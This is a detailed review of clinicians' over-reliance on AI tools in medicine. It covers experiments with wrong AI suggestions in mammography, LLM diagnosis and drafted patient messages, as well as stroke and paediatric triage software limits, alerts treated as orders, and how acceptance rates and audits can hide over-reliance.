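In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the tool seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

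Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, so a department that looked only at those cases would have thought its newest radiologists nearly as good as its best. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

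These large falls do not isolate the harm done by wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures in the middle column include any help that the radiologists got from correct suggestions. Some of the 12 images may also have been difficult enough for radiologists to rate wrongly without any advice. The last column does set an upper limit on the over-reliance rate, of about 80% for the inexperienced group and 55% for the very experienced. The true rate could be lower because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and choose a different wrong category.

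The radiologists also had little evidence for trusting the tool. Ten correct suggestions out of ten are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 31%, so they didn't justify checking less. The error rate in the next 40 was 30%. But 10 correct answers in a row feel like a good record, and clinicians often judge a new tool on about as many cases.

Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study on omission errors, which Dratsch's experiment did not examine. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed a cancer,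 the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Wrong prompts, but not correct ones, also changed how the readers' eyes moved over the images, which suggests that the tool affected where they searched as well as what they concluded. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only 10 readers and far more AI errors than real screening would produce.

The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. But unlike a colleague, an AI tool may advise on every scan in the department, so the same mistake can mislead every radiologist there.

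Experience seems to offer some protection, but the evidence from other tasks is weak. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians case descriptions of children, some with suggestions from an AI tool. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees 0% of the time. The published percentages imply four correct decisions out of six for the trained clinicians and none out of four for the trainees, which is too few to say much about trainees in general. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a strong protective effect of seniority among 20 trainee radiologists, but these trainees read written descriptions of breast images instead of the images.

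### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

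Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians with unmodified advice named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with faulty advice.

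These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the faulty-advice group contained no inserted errors. If that group did as well as the other on its three error-free cases, its physicians named the correct diagnosis in only about 62% of the faulty ones. Physicians were also free to ignore the model, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably even larger.

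The training evidently did not make these physicians immune, which is what Parasuraman and Manzey would have predicted. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Doctors don't accept everything a language model tells them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who had copied its answers would have done much better, so under-reliance may have been the larger problem, though Sánchez notes that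 poor prompting is another possible explanation. The same doctor could reject a correct answer and later accept a wrong one, because she has no easy way to tell whether an answer is correct.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this of laypeople, but physicians did it too, and deference was particularly strong when LLM explanations were shown first. Clinicians using a tool that drafts text always see the AI's answer first, because they begin with the draft.

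### Errors in drafted messages

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four.

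According to the summary from epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. That means that for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the error properly, including 7 to 9 who changed nothing. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have edited the text but left the error in. They had evidently read some of the draft, so a failure to look cannot fully explain the result.

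Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a similar tendency in a study of GPT-4 drafts. When physicians edited a draft, their replies were closer in length and content to the AI's replies than to those physicians wrote from scratch. This suggests that doctors tend to adjust the draft instead of asking what they would have written. That isn't necessarily bad, since the drafts contained more educational background for patients.

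In a survey, 90% of Biro's participants agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that judged the tool by staff satisfaction would have rated it highly, although more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty and the physicians failed to correct most of the faults. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many errors they would have made writing replies themselves.

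### From simulations to wards

These experiments show that clinicians can follow wrong advice, but a hospital cannot use their percentages as estimates for its own wards. Researchers include many errors so that they have enough to study. In Dratsch's main set, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms. In the LLM trial, the faulty-advice group received wrong recommendations for half of the cases, and in Biro's simulation, 22% of the messages had wrong drafts. Mass General Brigham describes a study of GPT-4 with no planted errors, in which 7.1% of drafts could have put a patient at risk if nobody had edited them. If doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in both cases, about 15% of all messages would go out with an error at the rate in Biro's simulation, and about 5% at the rate in the GPT-4 study.

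The two-thirds figure may not carry over either, and the true rate on a ward could be higher or lower than in a simulation. If complacency works as it did in the flight simulation, doctors will miss a larger share of errors when the tool is more consistent. But participants in an experiment may be less careful than they would be at work, because their mistakes don't harm real patients. They also know less about the patient. A family doctor may remember that a man is allergic to penicillin, but someone reading an invented case has only what is on the page.

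Experiments are also short. The registration of the LLM trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts among the possible causes of uncritical acceptance. A 75-minute session can't reproduce that fatigue, or months of working with a tool that is nearly always right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of LLM support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives. An experiment usually ends when the doctor makes a decision, but on a ward a pharmacist might query the wrong drug before the patient receives it.

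Some evidence comes from real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG (heart tracing) readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which can have serious side effects. The acceptance rate was much lower than in the mammogram and message experiments, perhaps because a doctor can reread an ECG fairly quickly.

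Clinicians in real clinics seem more sceptical of drafted messages than Biro's participants were. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several live pilots. Clinicians in the pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. Users have good reason to read closely when a tool needs correcting almost every time, so these pilots are weak evidence of what doctors will do when the drafts improve.

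*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs of copying in doctors' notes. The researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. That is too strong a claim about over-reliance, because the test looked for a systematic difference across all the notes and would probably have missed a few doctors copying a few wrong statements.

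## How staff come to depend on a tool for jobs it was not designed to do

In most of these experiments, clinicians used a tool for roughly its intended job, and their errors came from its wrong outputs. When staff use a tool for some other job, a patient can be harmed even if every output is correct. This usually happens because the designers assumed someone would keep doing a task, but that person stopped because the tool was there.

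| Form of unintended reliance | What the designers assumed | What staff do instead | Safeguard that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triage flag read as a diagnosis | A specialist will read the full scan before anyone decides on treatment | Decide from the alert and a small preview image | The specialist's interpretation |
| Silence read as an all-clear | Staff will read unflagged scans as carefully as before | Skim them or leave them until later | A careful, timely reading |
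| A colleague drops an earlier check | The tool will add a warning to the existing ones | See a problem and leave the tool to report it | The colleague's own warning |
| Use on untested patients | Staff will use the tool only for patients like those in its tests | Use it for everyone in the queue | Evidence that it works for this patient |
| A recommendation treated as an order | A clinician will weigh the alert against the patient's condition | Start the standard treatment because the alert fired | Bedside judgement |
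| A draft treated as a finished record | The clinician will correct it before signing | Sign it after a glance | The author's check of the facts |
| A general chatbot used for clinical decisions | People will use it for general questions and writing | Ask it about doses and diagnoses | The hospital's own testing and oversight |

### Stroke alerts on a phone

The best-documented case involves software that looks for large vessel occlusion, the kind of blocked brain artery that the stroke tool in Scaringi and colleagues' study was meant to find. A patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries. The software analyses the images and, if it finds signs of a blockage, alerts the people on a list set by the hospital. Under the clearance text for one product, reproduced in Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*, an alert may include a compressed preview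 of the scan, but clinicians must not use the preview for diagnosis and remain responsible for viewing the full images.

The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter sent to healthcare providers in April 2022, cited information from real-world use suggesting that some clinicians might not know the software was only for prioritising scans. The FDA warned of misdiagnosis leading to injury or death. It explained that the software cannot rule out a blockage, so a scan without a flag may still show one, and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain. The letter did not give the number of patients harmed or hospitals involved.

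In July 2023 the FDA added a study to the letter. Kunst and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification*, tested two products, one at each of two stroke centres, on consecutive patients with suspected strokes. They first calculated sensitivity for the internal carotid artery, which supplies the front of the brain, and M1, the first stretch of its largest branch. They recalculated it after adding M2, the smaller vessels into which M1 divides, and then again after adding the other main arteries, including those at the back of the brain.

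| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity for internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| With M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| With the other main arteries added | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans for which the software gave no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

In the largest arteries, hospital B's software did slightly better than its maker had reported and hospital A's did clearly worse. Across all the arteries, both missed about 40% of blockages. Hospital A's maker claimed to assess only the internal carotid and the branch that includes M1 and M2, so some of the misses were not malfunctions. This limited coverage becomes dangerous when a doctor assumes that the software checks every artery. Hospital B's maker hadn't specified which arteries its figure covered, so a doctor who followed the FDA's advice to read the labelling might still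 have had to phone the company.

An earlier study, *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke*, found much the same pattern in 1,822 scans. Sensitivity was 93.8% for blockages in the largest arteries and 74.6% when M2 blockages were included. Of the 190 blockages, 48 were in other arteries.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a patient the software does not flag has a blocked artery. About 10% of patients in the earlier study had a blockage, or 100 in every 1,000. If the software performs as it did at hospital B across all the arteries, it flags 59 of those 100 patients and misses 41. At the specificity that Kunst and colleagues found there for the largest arteries (97.9%), it also leaves about 881 of the other 900 patients unflagged. So 41 of 922 unflagged patients, or about one in 23, have a blocked artery. That risk is lower than the one in ten among all patients,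 but a doctor who sends unflagged patients to the back of the queue will delay treatment for some who urgently need it.

The absence of an alert can also mean that the software never produced a result, as happened with 11% of scans at hospital A. A doctor waiting for an alert on her phone can't tell a failed analysis from a negative result unless the system sends a separate message when an analysis fails.

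Kunst and colleagues used the original radiology reports as their reference standard, so they would not have counted a blockage that the radiologist also missed. They measured the software's performance, which shows how risky it would be to rely on the absence of an alert, but they did not measure how often doctors did so. There is little evidence on that beyond the real-world information that the FDA cited but did not specify. Three years after the letter, Aziz (2025), in *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, still described a "surprising lack of information" about who was using such software.

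The way alerts are delivered may encourage doctors to mistake them for diagnoses. The American College of Radiology (2023), the professional body for US radiologists, pointed out that makers commonly use their own mobile apps to send results to treating doctors, with little or no warning that the results are for triage only. The doctor deciding on treatment can therefore see the alert before a radiologist has looked at the scan. Radiologists have an obvious interest in not being bypassed, but the concern is consistent with the FDA's letter, and it is most serious when no expert is available to read the scan.

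### The radiographer's phone call

The Royal College of Radiologists' paediatric head-scan case shows how a tool can remove a safeguard before anyone reads an alert. The College labels the case a hypothetical illustration but also calls it an anonymised clinical example in the same appendix, so it shouldn't count as a documented incident.

The radiographer's silence is one of several things that go wrong for the child. Adult and child scans share one reporting list, so the radiologist can't easily pick out the cases the tool hasn't assessed. Nobody has made sure that staff know the tool's limits, either.

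Suppose that radiographers notice 80% of bleeds and phone to report them, and that the tool flags 90% of bleeds in adults. If the two miss bleeds independently, only 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of adult bleeds get no early warning. When radiographers stop phoning, this rises to 10%. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because faint bleeds are hard for both to detect. Children lose their only early warning, because the tool doesn't assess them, so the share of their bleeds without one rises from 20% to 100%.

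The designers may have intended the tool to prompt the radiographer to call the radiologist, whereas in the hypothetical case it gives her a reason not to. In the American College of Radiology's *Critical Test Result Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a model design for this kind of tool, the software alerts the radiographer to a possible bleed so that she can keep the patient from going home and ask the radiologist to look sooner.

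The department in the case keeps the tool for adults and changes its system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list, whether or not it looks abnormal. This fix is sensible and requires no AI. It makes some adults wait while radiologists read normal scans of children, which is probably a small drawback in a general hospital. But it doesn't bring back the radiographer's phone call, so adults whose bleeds the tool misses are no better off. The Royal College of Radiologists addresses this problem separately by recommending that radiographers report critical findings directly or check that the tool has moved the scan up.

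Some evidence suggests that similar mistakes have happened in real hospitals. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, Sammer (2022) passes on anecdotes from hospitals where a triage tool ran only on adults. In "at least a couple instances", staff saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed the tool had found nothing, when it had never analysed the scan. Sammer, who chairs the American College's working group on AI for children, does not report what happened to the patients.

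The Royal College also cites a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about an AI tool that missed a bleed inside a child's skull. It gives no hospital, date or outcome, and the example may be hypothetical. The warning appears to be the American College of Radiology's *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022), a memo to families and the medical community. The memo calls the threat immediate because the FDA had cleared all such triage tools only for adults.

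This could affect most children's CT scans. *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (Sammer, 2022) cites research in which children's hospitals performed just over a quarter of these scans. The rest took place in hospitals that also treat adults and may have bought a triage tool for them. Children there can wait longer even if all staff understand the tool. If a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and the tool moves four later adult scans ahead of a child's, the child waits another 40 minutes.

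### Alerts that become orders

A nurse may see that a tool's advice is wrong and still come under pressure to follow it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Nevada in which an elderly woman arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert, and the charge nurse (the senior nurse running the shift) told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

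This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The article also leaves open whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct, and an audit of the model's accuracy would have counted it as a success. The mistake was to treat a prediction about her illness as a decision about her treatment. The protocol required this, and Hart had to disobey a senior colleague to withhold the fluids. A less experienced nurse, or one on a temporary contract, might have given them despite disagreeing.

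Training such a nurse to be more sceptical would achieve little, since she is already sceptical. She needs permission to stop and someone to call who can settle the matter quickly. Hart got that only because the doctor happened to be within earshot.

Hospital policy can also require staff to respond to alerts they distrust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but bedside staff must assess every one. This takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that decisions remain with care teams and that it rigorously tests its tools. Both accounts could be true if nurses must spend time assessing every alert but can decide for themselves what it means.

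Nurses who question a tool early can meet resistance too. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, said that she and her colleagues came across as hostile to technology when they asked how a wearable vital-signs monitor would perform on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. The hospital dropped the device after piloting it for about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe attributes this to nurses spotting the sickest patients before the device did.

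A few nurses' stories, at least one of them from a union representative, can't establish how common such pressure is. But they are a good reason for a hospital not to assume that staff who follow a recommendation agree with it.

### Signed drafts and private chatbots

Biro and colleagues used a simulation to study doctors' failure to correct errors in AI-drafted messages. A further problem arises when the draft is a clinical note, because other staff take the doctor's signature to mean that she has checked the contents. They can't tell from the signed note how much of it she checked.

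Suppose the AI summary for the 78-year-old man with the bleed lists his blood thinner as a current medicine, and the ward doctor signs a discharge letter based on that summary. His family doctor now has a signed hospital letter as evidence that he should take the drug. If an AI tool later summarises his record, it may also draw on the letter, and the error will appear in two places that seem separate. Anyone who relies on the letter is acting reasonably, because a signed letter is normally a good source.

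A general chatbot is harder for a hospital to deal with, because the hospital may not have bought or installed it. Suppose a nurse on a night shift can't reach the pharmacist, so she asks a chatbot on her own phone how fast to run an infusion. The answer may well be right, but nobody at the hospital has tested the chatbot on such questions, and it has only the details she typed, which may not include the patient's poor kidney function. The company can also change the model without notifying the hospital. The nurse may have sent private patient information to an outside company, and if something goes wrong, investigators may find no copy of the exchange.

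The hospital's own systems can't count conversations on private phones, so a low count in its logs doesn't mean that staff use is low. A ban alone may just lead staff to stop mentioning what they do, and the nurse would still have no pharmacist. Offering an approved tool, such as Stanford's ChatEHR, seems more promising. But staff can also use an approved tool beyond its intended purpose, and can easily start seeking treatment advice from a chatbot meant to find facts in a record.

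### How the habits spread

Time pressure gives staff a reason to use a tool for more than it was designed to do. Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance on stroke software might come from people trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time. Tracing small arteries means scrolling through many images, which is hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. Some of the specialists who receive the alert also have less experience than a radiologist in reading these scans. Because brain cells die while the doctor examines the images, accepting the software's flag can feel like the responsible choice.

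Staff usually see no bad consequences from the habit. For example, a radiographer may never hear about a bleed that the tool missed if her shift ends before the radiologist opens the scan.

Staff turnover then removes the people who remember how the tool is supposed to work. If a hospital trains everyone when it introduces a tool and a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of those trained will remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). New radiographers learn from colleagues, who may tell them that "the AI picks up the bleeds", which is a fair summary for adults but omits that the tool does not cover children. The Royal College recommends covering AI tools in the induction of new staff, which would help if the induction explains what each tool does not cover as well as what it detects.

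Vague labelling makes such shorthand harder to correct. The American College of Radiology wants every device to carry a standard label that gives the ages of the patients it was tested on and warns users if the FDA has not cleared it for children. A warning beside each child's scan on the worklist would probably work better than one in a manual, because the radiographer would see it when deciding whether to call.

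Staffing cuts can make the habit permanent. At Mount Sinai, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about a quarter of a full-time job. But a nurse at the hospital testified to the New York City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If a hospital cut its nursing hours by the full amount such a tool appeared to save, nobody would have time for these checks, and the tool would become the only safeguard without anyone having decided that it should.

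The promised time savings may not exist. According to the same article, studies of AI tools that write notes from recorded consultations have found savings ranging from negligible to 22 minutes a day. If a manager cut posts expecting the tool to save hours, the remaining staff would have less time to check the notes than before.

### When an unplanned use is sensible

Clinicians often find good uses that a tool's designers didn't plan, and banning them all would waste some of the tool's value. A new use is reasonable if staff have openly described it, somebody has tested the tool on similar patients, and the old safeguard stays in place until the results justify removing it. The radiographer's habit in the College's case met none of these conditions. Nobody had proposed that the tool should replace her call or tested what would happen if it did, and she had already stopped making it.

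Using an adult triage tool for older children comes closer to relying on a tool for a job it was not designed to do. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, reports on a study that tested one such tool on 1,996 head scans from children aged six and over. The FDA has cleared the tool for detecting bleeds in adults. In the children's scans, its sensitivity was 94.2% and its specificity 94.7%. *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a preprint of the same study, reports that 172 of the scans showed a bleed, so the tool flagged 162 of these, missed 10 and raised about 97 false alarms. It also detected some bleeds that radiologists had missed.

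That is decent evidence for letting the tool move a ten-year-old's scan up the list, but the study included no children under six, so it provides no evidence for a two-year-old. It also doesn't justify dropping the radiographer's call. The tool missed about one bleed in 17, and its negative predictive value of 99.4% is high mainly because more than 90% of the children had no bleed, so a negative result is not an all-clear. The study used old scans, so it couldn't test how staff would behave. Sammer, one of its authors, told Hall that the more important questions are whether the tool speeds up care in practice and what happens to the patients it does not prioritise.

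It is harder to judge whether staff should rely on stroke alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a cluster randomised trial (one that randomises groups, such as hospitals, instead of individual patients) in which AI detection of blocked arteries was associated with shorter delays before treatment. The review suggests that the benefit may come partly from notifying the team sooner. If so, taking the alerts off doctors' phones could harm patients. A doctor can reasonably use an unconfirmed flag to call in the team and prepare the room while a radiologist reads the scan. The harm from a false alarm is then limited to a wasted journey, as long as somebody has the authority to send the team home.

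## Why high agreement between staff and tool can hide over-reliance

How often staff accept a tool's outputs is the easiest sign of reliance to collect, because the software can record it automatically. Suppose two departments each use the same tool on 1,000 cases. In both, the tool is right on 950 cases and wrong on 50, and staff accept 95% of its outputs.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
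| Right outputs accepted | 940 of 950 | 910 of 950 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| All outputs accepted | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 80 |

The last row assumes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer. Department B makes four times as many errors as department A. It would have made only 50 errors if its staff had accepted every output.

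Counting overrides gives the same false impression. Staff in each department override the tool 50 times, but 40 of the overrides in A correct an error, while 40 in B replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What an acceptance rate can rule out

An acceptance rate mixes over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) with under-reliance (rejecting right ones). If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

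acceptance rate = (1 − e) × (1 − under-reliance rate) + e × over-reliance rate.

When e is 5%, right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so the acceptance rate mostly reflects what staff do with right outputs. An acceptance rate of 95% is compatible with any over-reliance rate from 0% to 100%. Out of 1,000 outputs, staff could have accepted all 950 right ones and none of the 50 wrong ones, or 900 right ones and all 50 wrong ones.

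Very high acceptance is more informative. If staff accept 990 of the 1,000 outputs and only 950 are right, they have accepted at least 40 of the 50 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of at least 80%. But a hospital can make this calculation only if it knows the tool's error rate on its own patients. If the tool were wrong on 1% of cases instead of 5%, staff could accept 99% of its outputs without making a mistake.

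A change in the acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. If department A's rate rises from 95% to about 97%, the maker may have cut the tool's error rate from 5% to 2% while staff behaved as before, or the tool may be unchanged and the over-reliance rate may have tripled to 60%. A manager would probably welcome the rise in either case.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. The review concludes that neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

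Even a score that takes correctness into account can mislead if it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

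The formulas also assume that an output is either right or wrong and that staff either accept or reject it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that text from an LLM can be partly correct. A doctor who fixes one error in a drafted message and misses another has both overridden the draft and over-relied on it, so for text a hospital has to count individual errors rather than edits.

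### Comparing the first answer with the final one

The over-reliance rate counts every accepted error, whether or not the tool changed the clinician's judgement. Suppose a tool misses a bleed. One radiologist would have missed it anyway. Another sees it but changes her mind because the tool has not flagged the scan. Both have accepted a wrong output, but the tool misled only the second.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed separating such cases by recording what people decide before they see the AI's advice as well as afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which amount to

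relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice / all cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong.

Someone who copied every output would score 100% on relative AI reliance but 0% on relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed correct advice and resisted wrong advice would score 100% on both.

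Suppose department B had recorded first answers for its 1,000 cases, with these results:

| First answer | Tool's output | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 | 850 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 60% (60 of 100), and relative self-reliance is 29% (10 of 35). The tool corrected 60 errors and caused 25 new ones, so the department made 80 errors instead of the 115 it would have made without the tool. A hospital that knew only the over-reliance rate, which is the 80% of wrong outputs that staff accepted, might have switched off a tool that was useful on balance.

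The same over-reliance rate could have a different cause. If staff had been wrong at first on 40 of the tool's 50 errors and had kept their right answers on the other 10, they would still have accepted 40 wrong outputs. Their relative self-reliance would be 100%, because they never abandoned a right answer to follow the tool. Teaching these staff to doubt the tool would help little, since they make the same mistakes without it. They need help with difficult cases, perhaps from a second reader.

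Both measures exclude cases where the first answer and the tool agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies this by saying that such cases do not clearly signal reliance. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves only 135 of department B's 1,000 cases that count towards either measure. Relative self-reliance is calculated from just 35 of them, so a measured rate of 29% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 45%.

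Researchers do not all use the same formula for over-reliance. An appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review defines it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For department B, that is 25 out of 135, or 19%, compared with 80% under the definition used here. Before comparing itself with a published figure, a hospital should check the denominator and who took part. In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited laypeople or online workers rather than people with expertise in the task.

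### Why routine care seldom provides a first answer

In 20 of those 22 experiments, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Hospital work rarely follows this order. A triage tool rearranges the worklist before the radiologist opens a scan, and a drafted reply is on the screen before the doctor has thought about what to write. The doctor never forms a first answer in these cases, so nobody can recover one from the logs.

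A hospital could ask staff to record their own answer before they see the tool's output. This takes extra time and may change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure, since physicians in the Columbia research deferred less to an AI if they formed their own view first. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept advice) among the methods that have improved reliance in experiments. Staff who record first answers for a week may therefore look more independent than they are for the rest of the year, so the exercise might work better as a permanent safeguard than as a measurement.

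Some workflows produce a first answer as a by-product. An emergency doctor often writes down what she sees on a chest X-ray before the radiologist reports it, and the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that auditors look at these notes. A note counts as a first answer only if the doctor wrote it before seeing the tool's result.

### How reliance distorts an accuracy audit

Many hospitals will use the signed report as the reference standard when they audit the tool, because every scan has one. But if the radiologist relied on the tool when writing the report, the audit partly compares the tool with itself.

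Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the tool flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Radiologists confirm all 80. If they also check the unflagged scans carefully, they might find 16 of the 20 cases the tool missed. The reports then contain 96 cases, and measured against these reports, the tool's sensitivity is 80 out of 96, or 83%. If the radiologists defer to the tool and find only 4 of the 20, the reports contain 84 cases. The tool's measured sensitivity is then higher, at 80 out of 84, or 95%, because the radiologists caught fewer of its mistakes.

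In general, if S is the true sensitivity and c is the share of the tool's misses that readers catch,

measured sensitivity = S / (S + (1 − S) × c).

The measured figure matches the true figure only when readers catch every miss. If they catch none, the tool scores 100% no matter how poor it is.

Deference can also hide a tool's decline. Suppose a scanner upgrade reduces the tool's true sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Careful readers, who catch 80% of the tool's misses, would see measured sensitivity fall from 83% to 74%, which ought to prompt questions. If readers in the deferring department now find 4 of the 30 misses, measured sensitivity is 70 out of 74, or 95%, the same as before to the nearest percentage point.

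### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists' example protocol, for a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, is open to this problem. In its more detailed version, software searches the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and auditors compare the results with the tool's findings. Where the tool and the report differ, someone, ideally an expert radiologist, reviews the case to establish the truth. Where they agree, the protocol counts the case as a true positive or a true negative without further review.

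If the tool and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the audit records a true negative. In the College's simpler version, auditors look at the image and report for every X-ray the tool flagged, so they can catch false alarms that radiologists accepted, but they don't look at unflagged X-rays.

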